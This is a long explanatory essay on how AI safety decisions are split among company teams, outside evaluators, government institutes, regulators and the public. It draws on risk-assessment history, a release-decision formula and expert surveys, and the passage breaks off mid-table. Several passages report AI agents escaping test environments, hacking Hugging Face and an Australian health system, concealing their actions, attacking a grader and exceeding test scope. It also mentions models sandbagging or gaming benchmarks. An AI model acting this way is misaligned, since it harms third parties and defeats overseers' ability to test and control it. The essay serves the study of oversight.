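# How decisions about AI safety are divided among technical, regulatory and public bodies

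## The bodies that review AI safety and the decisions they share

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Customers use these models to write software and do research, and increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can do harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and an agent can take actions that nobody asked for.

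Engineers, officials, judges, elected politicians and occasionally members of the public help decide whether a frontier model is safe enough. Scientific American's *Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone*, an editorial from ChatGPT's early days, argued that no single agency could manage the job, because the same technology runs chatbots, drug research and self-driving cars. Frontier models add another difficulty, because even for one model in one use, "is it safe enough?" consists of several smaller questions, and the people best placed to answer one of them may be no better placed than others to answer the next.

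### From training to release

Before a company trains a model to write software and operate other programs for its customers, its staff have to decide which harms to test for. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, covers medical tools that work less well for ethnic minorities, engineered viruses and systems that humans might be unable to control. It notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. If the company chooses cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (a model acting against its developers' wishes when they cannot reliably stop it), its tests may be excellent and still reveal nothing about biased medical advice.

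During training, the company runs evaluations, which are tests of a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards, and compares the results with thresholds it wrote beforehand. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran evaluations and judged the result, and its own policy then required stronger safeguards.

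Safety decisions start well before any customer sees the model, because even evaluations can be dangerous if an agent gets out of the test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages: research in a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from the outside), use by the company's own staff, and use by the public, with incident response alongside. The imagined company faces a smaller version of the release decision each time its model moves to the next stage.

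When safeguards block most requests for help with an attack but let a few through, as they did in Astra's tests, someone has to decide how many failures are too many. Acceptable risk is the level that someone with authority decides to tolerate in return for the benefits, and evaluations cannot determine it. A bank whose engineers want to use the model to find security holes in their own systems might tolerate a failure rate that would alarm a hospital with no security team. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), grants that the risks of AI can never fall to zero but thinks that good choices can make them very small. Someone must still decide how small they have to be, and other people bear the consequences of that decision.

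Once there is a standard, someone must judge whether the evidence meets it. The company might submit a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. There can also be disputes over whether the evidence exists. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI might have broken the law. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments, which estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, despite committing to do so, including for loss of control. Resolving that complaint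 would require an audit, an outside check of whether a company meets a stated standard or keeps its stated commitments. An auditor could do much of this work without testing Astra.

The next decision is how widely to release the model. The company can offer it to its own staff, to a few selected customers or to everyone. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers the model runs on, so that anyone can download and run it. The company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Use by staff matters too, because they can use a model to help build its successor even if it is never released to customers. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model for this work.

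After a model is released, the remaining decision is when to withdraw it. Users may find a way around the safeguards, or the model may behave in ways it never did in testing. The company then has to weigh the harm against the trouble that withdrawal would cause customers who depend on the model. Anyone outside the company who wants to overrule its decision first has to learn that something went wrong.

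### The bodies that may take part

In technical review, specialists test and analyze what a system can do and how well its safeguards work. Company safety teams build the tests and safeguards, and they report to the executives and boards who decide whether the company goes ahead. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's internal Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They described all three bodies as responsible for overseeing safety.

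Outside evaluators are organizations that test a company's models or examine its safety practices with its permission. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began such work at OpenAI in November 2026, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Government institutes also test models and study their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US has CAISI, a testing center in the Commerce Department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organizations in ten other countries. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out AISI's purpose under its original name, said one reason to do this work inside government is that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that companies do not have.

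Regulatory review is a decision in which a public authority applies a law to particular companies and products. The authority has legal power to demand evidence, set conditions, fine companies or stop their products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares the voluntary arrangements for AI with car safety regulation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both measures the danger, by running cars into walls with crash test dummies inside, and sets national standards. It also shares the test data with the public.

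Public review is scrutiny by citizens or on their behalf, through consultations, citizens' assemblies, legislatures or courts. Legislatures pass the laws that regulators apply, and question ministers and company executives about the results. Courts decide whether a company or a regulator has broken the law, and can order a remedy. The organizers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Layered oversight means that two or more separate bodies review the same system or decision.

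### Four strengths of power

These bodies differ in their knowledge and their powers. The weakest power is to advise. An adviser who thinks the imagined model's safeguards are poor can tell the company or a minister, but can do little if ignored. A body with the power to inspect is harder to mislead because it can see the model, the test records and the staff for itself. A body that can set conditions might allow the release only to customers whose identity the company has checked, or only after a second team has repeated the tests. The strongest power is to forbid the training, release or continued use of a model.

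A body that holds one of the four powers does not always hold the lesser ones. A court, for example, may be able to forbid a release without having any inspectors of its own. It also matters where a power comes from. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares outside evaluators working inside AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their daily work is comparable, but a bank supervisor acts for a public authority, while the evaluator is there because the company agreed, unless a law provides otherwise. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, interviewed by Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, called such arrangements "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" as long as the companies' commitments are neither firm nor public.

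The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more expertise than legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before their release, and with drawing top technical staff into government at lower pay than industry offers. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to mandate requirements. If the imagined company ignored AISI's findings, AISI could not hold up the release.

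Parliament, by contrast, could forbid a whole class of models by statute, but its members run no tests and depend on what others tell them. When the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined AI safety in 2026, it relied on witnesses and written submissions, as such committees do. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists as a weakness of the present British system that nothing guarantees action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

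No country follows one fixed pattern, and the law in force changes who has the last word. In outline the work divides like this:

| Decision | Who supplies evidence or advice | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which harms count | Company safety teams, government institutes, citizens' assemblies | Legislatures and regulators for binding rules; company boards for the company's own policy |
| 2. What the model can do | Company safety teams, outside evaluators, government institutes | Nobody by authority alone, though a regulator or court may have to choose between rival findings |
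| 3. How much risk is acceptable | Technical reviewers on likelihood and severity; citizens' assemblies and consultations on what people will tolerate | Legislatures, or regulators acting under a law; company boards where no law applies |
| 4. Whether the evidence meets the standard | Outside evaluators, auditors, government institutes | Regulators, and courts on appeal; company boards where the standard is voluntary |
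| 5. Whether to release | Company safety teams, outside evaluators, government institutes | Company boards, unless a public authority has power to set conditions or refuse |
| 6. When to withdraw | Company monitoring staff, users, outside researchers, government institutes | Company boards; regulators or courts where the law lets them order it |

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

People had proposed slowing AI down as early as 2023. Amodei thought the idea made little sense then, because models could not yet act coherently as agents, so people could learn little from them about the dangers of agents. By the summer of 2026, models could act as agents. Rough recounts that during an internal evaluation, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, reached the internet, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had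 done. Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He heads a rival company, though he says similar, less severe incidents happened at his own. Even if his forecast is wrong, the incident matters to the design of oversight. The harm fell on another company but began inside the developer during testing, so a review that starts at release would have come too late.

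A second case raised the question of who finds out about an incident, and when. In June, also during an internal test, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system and accessed health care records, according to Hall in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. Knox (2026) reports in *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act* that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the intrusion only in September.

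The British government answered the summer's incidents by announcing a capability to respond when AI agents go wrong. In the US, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29 and promised to police themselves. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News, and in early December VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

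The companies' leaders also started asking for outside checks. Amodei's September essay promised evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei went further on November 30, suggesting Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government authority to block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

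Critics distrusted these proposals because of who made them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones cannot. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such a consequential technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

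Sacks's point about cost would apply to almost any binding rule, whoever wrote it. The other two objections are about who decides, and better testing does not resolve them. Even if an evaluator checks the imagined company against its own thresholds honestly and well, the company will still have chosen which harms count and how much risk to run. The Commons committee concluded that the Government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps it found in the British system is that nobody has yet defined those risks.

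## Questions of fact and questions of acceptable risk

The Commons committee left it to government to decide which risks society accepts, following a principle that regulators of chemicals and food have used for decades. Experts estimate the risk, and a body that answers to the public decides whether to accept it. This division is hard to maintain in practice, because experts make value judgments while they estimate, and officials affect the estimate when they choose which questions to ask the experts.

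### Why a probability does not settle a release

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model. Release brings a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous, both compared with keeping the model back. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the average result of releasing it is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

If an AI system has probability p of causing a loss L and otherwise brings a benefit B, its expected net benefit is above zero only when p is below B/(B + L). That cutoff is 1% if the loss would be 99 times the benefit, and 10% if it would be 9 times the benefit.

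If the experts put p at 5% and B is 1, release loses 4 on average when L is 99 (0.95 − 4.95) and gains 0.5 when L is 9 (0.95 − 0.45). Two people can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about the release, because one thinks the possible harm is 99 times as important as the benefit and the other thinks it is 9 times as important. More testing would make them agree only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%, and between those values someone has to weigh B against L.

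The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose L is 99 times B, but the company would collect the whole benefit and bear only a tenth of the loss. Its own cutoff is then about 9%, so at a 5% risk it would expect to gain by releasing the model, while society as a whole would expect to lose. This can happen even if everyone at the company is careful and honest. The conflict is probably the best reason to give the decision to a body that answers to the people who would bear the rest of the loss.

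The formula is incomplete. A company can also delay the release or limit it to a few customers, and each option has its own B and L. Averages can also treat a tiny chance of an enormous harm as equivalent to a larger chance of a modest one. A legislature could reasonably reject that equivalence, especially when the harm would be permanent, and an evaluator has no special authority to say it is wrong.

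### From the Red Book to the European Food Safety Authority

The best-known statement of the principle, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), came out of disputes about chemicals. By the early 1980s critics had challenged US regulators' decisions on saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation, and Congress ordered a study of how agencies assessed such risks. People often call the resulting report the "Red Book" (National Academies, *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*).

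The committee that wrote it defined risk assessment as using the facts to work out what exposure to a hazard does to people's health. Risk management meant weighing the possible responses and choosing one, with engineering, economic, social and political concerns taken into account. A full assessment has four steps:

- Hazard identification asks whether a chemical causes an illness at all.
- Dose-response assessment asks how the probability of illness changes with the amount of exposure.
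- Exposure assessment asks how much of the chemical reaches people, before or after controls.
- Risk characterization describes the resulting risk, including how uncertain it is.

The committee did not think these steps were purely factual. Toxicologists may know what high doses do but have to infer the effects of low ones, and the answer can depend on which mathematical model they use. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" because they mix scientific judgment with policy. It wanted agencies to settle them in advance through written guidelines, and to publish assessments explaining why the assessors had chosen one method of inference over another.

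The committee also concluded that regulators should keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and their documents. It did not think it appropriate to move assessors into a separate organization, although many people now associate the Red Book with that idea. It had compared arrangements at four agencies and found no clear advantage in any of them. It judged that the main problem was a shortage of data, which reorganization would not fix, and that assessors in a separate body would be less responsive to what regulators needed to know. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was one of the four, and an EPA history of its work on risk describes how it built the report's principles into its practices.

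Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), foot and mouth disease and dioxin contamination had damaged public trust in the European Union's food regulation. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to give independent scientific opinions and left the decisions mainly to the European Commission, an institutional separation that the American committee had advised against. The law lets decision-makers consider ethical, economic, social and traditional factors alongside EFSA's findings. An official can therefore accept everything EFSA concludes about a substance and still have reasons to decide either way.

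The Commission thought the separation had worked. In its case for amending the law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)179* (2018), it credited EFSA with putting food law on a sounder scientific basis and limiting disagreements among scientific bodies. But the Commission was judging its own system without a comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from separation and how much from better data and more money.

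The same memorandum recorded public controversy over the weedkiller glyphosate and complaints that EFSA relied on studies paid for by the companies seeking approval. It also explained that European and national assessors sometimes reached different conclusions partly because the officials they worked for had asked them different questions. Officials could therefore still shape an assessment through the questions they set, even when they were organizationally separate from the assessors.

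### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had found a different weakness eleven years before the Red Book. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he argued that scientists cannot answer some questions that look factual, which he called "trans-scientific".

His first example was radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit then in force, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, if the effect rose in proportion to the dose. An experimenter would need about 8 billion mice to check this directly at the usual 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%.

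Rare accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers combined the failure rates of components to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year. They could not prove they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. To observe the rate directly, they would have needed to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, which at the estimated rate would produce about one accident.

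The same arithmetic applies to testing AI agents. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without trying to escape its test environment, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of escape attempts is below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Computers make this more practical than breeding mice, but the runs would also have to resemble real use. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) also points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a model, unlike a mouse, may recognize that it is in a test and deliberately underperform or hide its aims.

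A letter to the journal that published Weinberg's essay, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, criticized him for mixing questions that are unanswerable in principle with those that are unanswerable only in the present state of knowledge. The distinction is useful for AI. Better methods for looking inside models might one day show whether a model is hiding its abilities, but no method will show how much risk a hospital's patients should bear so that a bank can find security holes faster.

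Weinberg's solution was to send different questions to different forums, which he illustrated with the proposed supersonic airliner. Scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer. For the disputed effect of the engines' exhaust on the ozone layer, he favored hearings at which opposing experts could question each other. Whether to build the aircraft at all was a matter for politics. He thought scientists had a special duty to say where their knowledge ran out, but often failed to do so because experts with a position to defend dislike admitting that a question has no answer.

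He also thought public debate could make technology safer. American reactors had containment shells when Soviet pressurized-water reactors did not, and he partly credited open debate in the United States. He conceded that an influential American committee of safety experts might explain the difference instead, and comparing only two countries cannot separate these causes.

### Value judgments inside the estimate

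The philosopher Richard Rudner had already argued, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), that values enter even into the answerable questions that Weinberg left to science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than a factory inspector demands about a minor defect. Before the Manhattan Project's scientists set off the first atomic bomb, they had to accept the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered what probability they had required and why they had thought it high enough.

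Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities and let other people act on them. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof suits them all, and scientists do better not to accept or reject it. The 5% estimate in the release example is the kind of answer Jeffrey wanted. Rudner had anticipated this reply. Someone who reports 5% has accepted that 5% is the right figure, and had to decide when the evidence for it was good enough.

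Jeffrey's advice is still worth following where experts can, since reporting a probability hides less than declaring something "safe". But it cannot remove every judgment, because experts make many of them before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, showed this in 2000 with studies of dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumors. Some slides were borderline, and counting them as tumors makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as harmless, so a pathologist cannot avoid leaning toward one kind of error.

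An evaluator testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks may get borderline results, such as when the model finds a security flaw but fails to exploit it, or succeeds only after a hint. The evaluator has to decide whether to count these as successes, which risks a false alarm, or as failures, which risks missing a dangerous ability.

In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argued that values may properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands in such work, but may not be used in place of evidence. So an evaluator may insist on more trials because an error could kill people, but may not record a failure as a success because the company has already announced a launch date. In practice, outsiders can check whether an evaluator has respected this distinction only if the evaluator publishes the rule for borderline cases before seeing the results, which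 is close to what the Red Book committee wanted from its guidelines.

### Drawing the line and redrawing it

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientists who advise American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff distinguished regulatory science, which is research done to inform a rule, from ordinary research. Regulatory scientists work to deadlines on questions chosen by officials, often with data from companies that have a stake in the answer, and they may not agree on what counts as good evidence. She found that advisers spent much of their effort negotiating which matters were "science" and which were "policy". Whoever draws that boundary also decides who can take part in the discussion, because labeling a matter technical excludes most people.

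The advisory committees Jasanoff studied often produced conclusions that the parties could accept, partly through negotiation. She did not conclude that the facts were arbitrary or that advisers were useless, but her work undermines the idea that anyone can permanently fix the line between fact and value before the advisers begin.

The National Research Council moved to a similar position in 1996, when another of its committees published *Understanding Risk*. The committee held that a description of a risk should serve a particular decision. It recommended alternating between analysis, in which specialists use systematic methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation, in which officials, specialists and affected people discuss what to ask and what the answers mean. Either can lead to more work on the other. In the release example, hospital managers might point out that the analysts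 had counted stolen records but ignored canceled operations. The analysts would then estimate the cancellations, and the new figures might change what the managers were willing to tolerate.

Deliberation is slow, and it gives well-organized interests more chances to press their case. A company that releases several models a year could hardly repeat it for each one, but it could use deliberation for the standards that apply to all of them and leave specialists to judge individual models against those standards. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, also favors deliberation over a purely technical approach, and complains that the EU's AI Act has no mechanism for assessing AI's benefits alongside its risks. Without an account of those benefits, an authority cannot work out a cutoff for acceptable risk.

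### Who counts as an expert

If affected people join the discussion, someone has to decide which of them are there as citizens and which as experts. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans addressed this question by basing expertise on experience, whatever a person's qualifications. People with contributory expertise know enough to do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise can talk fluently with its practitioners but can't do the work themselves, as might be true of a good specialist journalist.

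Collins and Evans's favorite example came from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached their hills. Government scientists at first expected restrictions on selling sheep to last a few weeks, because they assumed radioactive cesium would behave as it does in clay soils. It behaved differently in the acidic, peaty soil of the hills. The farmers had no scientific credentials, but they knew the land and how their sheep grazed, and the scientists gave that knowledge too little weight. Collins and Evans would have counted the farmers as experts on those matters, but not a Londoner who was merely worried about the lamb. The Londoner's worry belonged in the political decision, where everyone's vote counts equally, whatever their expertise.

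A technical review of a cyber-capable model could use the same test, which would admit the person who keeps an old hospital network running, with or without a degree in machine learning. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written before the UK's 2023 AI summit, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger give a medical example of what happens when relevant people are left out. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were less accurate on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic they routinely failed to detect dangerously low levels in some of the worst-hit groups. If the people who designed and checked the devices had been more representative, they might have caught this plain measurement error.

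The choice of experts can also affect the estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic AI risk. Those who knew the ideas rated the danger differently from those who did not. A panel chosen for its knowledge of catastrophic risk may therefore give a different estimate from a panel of leading machine learning researchers. Publishing how the members were chosen would at least let the body that receives their estimate take this into account.

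In 2003, Jasanoff and Wynne each objected that Collins and Evans's theory assumed everyone already knew what the question was. Experts can settle how often a model helps attackers without settling whether attacks were the right thing to study. The objection seems correct, but Collins and Evans's test is still useful for staffing a technical review once people with a wider range of interests have agreed on what the review should look for.

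### Who sets the capability thresholds

Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, such as the "Critical" level that Astra reached, is largely a job for testers. The right level at which to add safeguards, or to stop, depends on how much harm people will tolerate and what they would give up to avoid it.

Companies mostly make both decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse reported that, as of September 2025, their thresholds were not always well defined. Anthropic had yet to specify the capabilities that would put a model at its next safety level, though it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, but had not decided which scores would trigger a response. Anthropic's policy also allowed it to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead. This provision changes the risk the company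 will accept because of what a competitor does, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

American public bodies had largely not defined an acceptable level of AI risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes guidance on managing AI risk, recommended that companies determine their own risk tolerances. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Because a public authority chose that figure, people who think it is too strict or too lax know whom to challenge.

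In the Red Book's four steps, a test of whether a model can break into well-protected systems is mainly hazard identification. The risk also depends on how many people can use the model, how well its safeguards hold and how quickly defenders repair their systems. Two companies could create very different risks by giving models with identical abilities to different groups of users. A threshold based only on ability leaves the later steps to the company's judgment, so a public body that wanted to control the risk would also have to set terms for access and safeguards.

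This argument does not require officials to write the tests. An accountable body could set the tolerable probability of a given harm, or rank the harms, and ask specialists to turn that into a threshold that testers can use. The specialists would still make the kind of judgments Rudner and Douglas described, but under instructions from outside the company.

### A safety board with a technical remit

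Hastings-Woodhouse tries to design an institution that separates questions of fact from questions of value. She imagines that the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, into one project under its control. She takes no position on whether it should. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse each larger training run and each use of a new model in the project's own research. A model could move to its next stage only if a supermajority of the board accepted a safety case presented by the project's engineers.

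The board would judge only technical safety, as far as possible. The wider government would decide how to use the AI strategically and whether to negotiate with a rival country after a pause. This division is partly meant to avoid concentrating power. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage. This is a firmer separation than the Red Book committee wanted, and she justifies it by the size of the stakes and the danger that rivalry between countries would distort the estimates.

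She concedes that there is "not a bright line" between safety and strategy. Board members who fear that an adversary is close behind may tolerate more risk without realizing they are doing so. The same difficulty arises with a model that makes intelligence forecasts. The board could test how often the model invents things, but whether its forecasts might provoke another country is a wider question.

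A larger problem is that the same paper has the board set the acceptable level of risk, though its members would be chosen for their understanding of the technical dangers. The paper suggests that the board might tolerate less risk of permanently losing control of AI than of power becoming concentrated, and ranking those dangers is a major political choice. The plan does separate the team that estimates risk from the board that decides how much to accept, but specialists do both jobs.

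Congress could solve much of this problem by setting the tolerances in the law that creates the board, or by requiring the board to propose them for a vote. The board would then judge whether the evidence met a standard chosen by elected officials. It would still have to interpret that standard when the evidence was poor, which may be most of the time for very advanced models. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that engineers sometimes won't be able to make a convincing safety case, and that the project will then have to pause.

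### What 272 experts said about responsibility

Experts have also given their views on who should deal with AI's risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all three. It covered 24 risks, from privacy loss to AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Specialists rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

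For each risk, the experts rated seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers reported medians, and counted a rating as a consensus when more than 60% of the experts chose the median and at least 90% were within a point of it. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. Members of the public and others affected by AI without necessarily using it usually scored 2 or 3. On a separate scale for vulnerability, AI users and affected people scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while developers typically scored 3 or 4.

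Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard here, because the actors best able to prevent harm would not suffer most of it. The company with a private cutoff of 9% was an example. They add that the same split is normal in aviation and medicine, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability push the responsible parties to act. They found these mechanisms undeveloped or missing in AI.

The survey is good evidence of what this group of specialists believed in late 2025, but weaker evidence about the size of the risks. The average expert gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new measures, and 12% with practical, cost-effective ones. But people especially worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, and in earlier research specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good records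 did. The definition of catastrophe also included both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which few people would consider equally bad. The researchers observe that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, but that judgment comes from the frameworks, not the survey.

A larger or better-balanced panel would not solve the main difficulty with the responsibility score. The score combined three things: who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose actions contribute to it. A company might score 5 because it alone understands the model, and a regulator because it alone can issue an order, so equal scores do not show how they should share the work. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. Better data might show whether a cloud provider could have stopped an attack, but whether the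 provider should pay for failing to do so depends on what people think is fair.

The low scores for affected people are also easy to misread, because the researchers did not ask the experts whether these people should have a say in how much risk to accept. One expert said that affected people lacked the power to reduce the risks, and that holding them responsible would put the blame in the wrong place. That is a good reason not to make patients fix a hospital's software, but it has no bearing on whether patients should help decide, through a legislature or a citizens' assembly, how much risk the hospital runs.

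## Technical review by companies, outside evaluators and government institutes

Patients and hospital managers cannot usefully discuss how much risk to accept until somebody has found out what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To find this out, specialists develop a test, collect evidence with it, judge the evidence and report their conclusions. Companies do most of this work on their own models. Outside evaluators and government institutes repeat parts of it, and how much they learn depends largely on what the company lets them see.

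### What each step requires

To develop a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network, specialists work out what an attacker would try, build a practice network and decide what counts as success. Companies, outside evaluators and government institutes all write such tests. They need little access to the model they plan to test while writing them, because they can try out a draft on a similar model.

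Evaluators can see whether a break-in succeeds, but it is harder to know what to measure when testing for a disposition to escape human control, which may never show in a model's behavior. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the model may have learned in training to game them. Cotra thinks outside groups should aim to verify and audit safety claims, but worries that people talk about doing so as if the science were further along than it is.

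Collecting the evidence is where access matters most. Evaluators distinguish roughly four levels:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Give the model questions and tasks, and record the results | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it was holding back |
| Partial internals ("gray-box") | Also see some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Most of what happens inside the model |
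| Full internals ("white-box") | Examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it works | How the company trained the model and how staff use it |
| Staff and documents | Interview engineers and read training records, monitoring logs and incident reports | Whatever the company did not record or hand over |

An evaluator may also need a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot use. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.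 AISI has since changed the practice. Evaluators who want deeper access need good containment of their own, because testing a dangerous ability can cause real harm.

Company staff usually judge the results first, deciding whether they cross a threshold. An outside evaluator may go through the underlying records or read only the company's written account of them. An evaluator who reads only the account can find flaws in the argument, but will probably not find an incident that the company overlooked.

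In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's actions, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. They found the set while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for outside review therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had assessed anything, although this is only one case and Anthropic's own staff made the discovery.

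The last step is reporting, in which the evaluator has to decide how much it can safely tell the public. Criminals can learn from test results how to misuse a model, and companies also want to keep secrets from competitors. Most technical reviews therefore have a full version for a few readers and a shorter one for everyone else.

### Nine auditing regimes compared

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in older industries to work out which parts of the technical review of AI governments should do themselves. Eight were American: airworthiness certification of civil aircraft, authorization of radio devices, approval of medical software, audits of public companies' annual reports, risk monitoring of financial securities, and cybersecurity checks on nuclear plants, government contractors and the electricity grid. The ninth was the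 EU's regime for large online platforms.

For each regime they estimated seven factors, using rough stand-ins that they sorted into high, medium and low:

| Factor | What it describes | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
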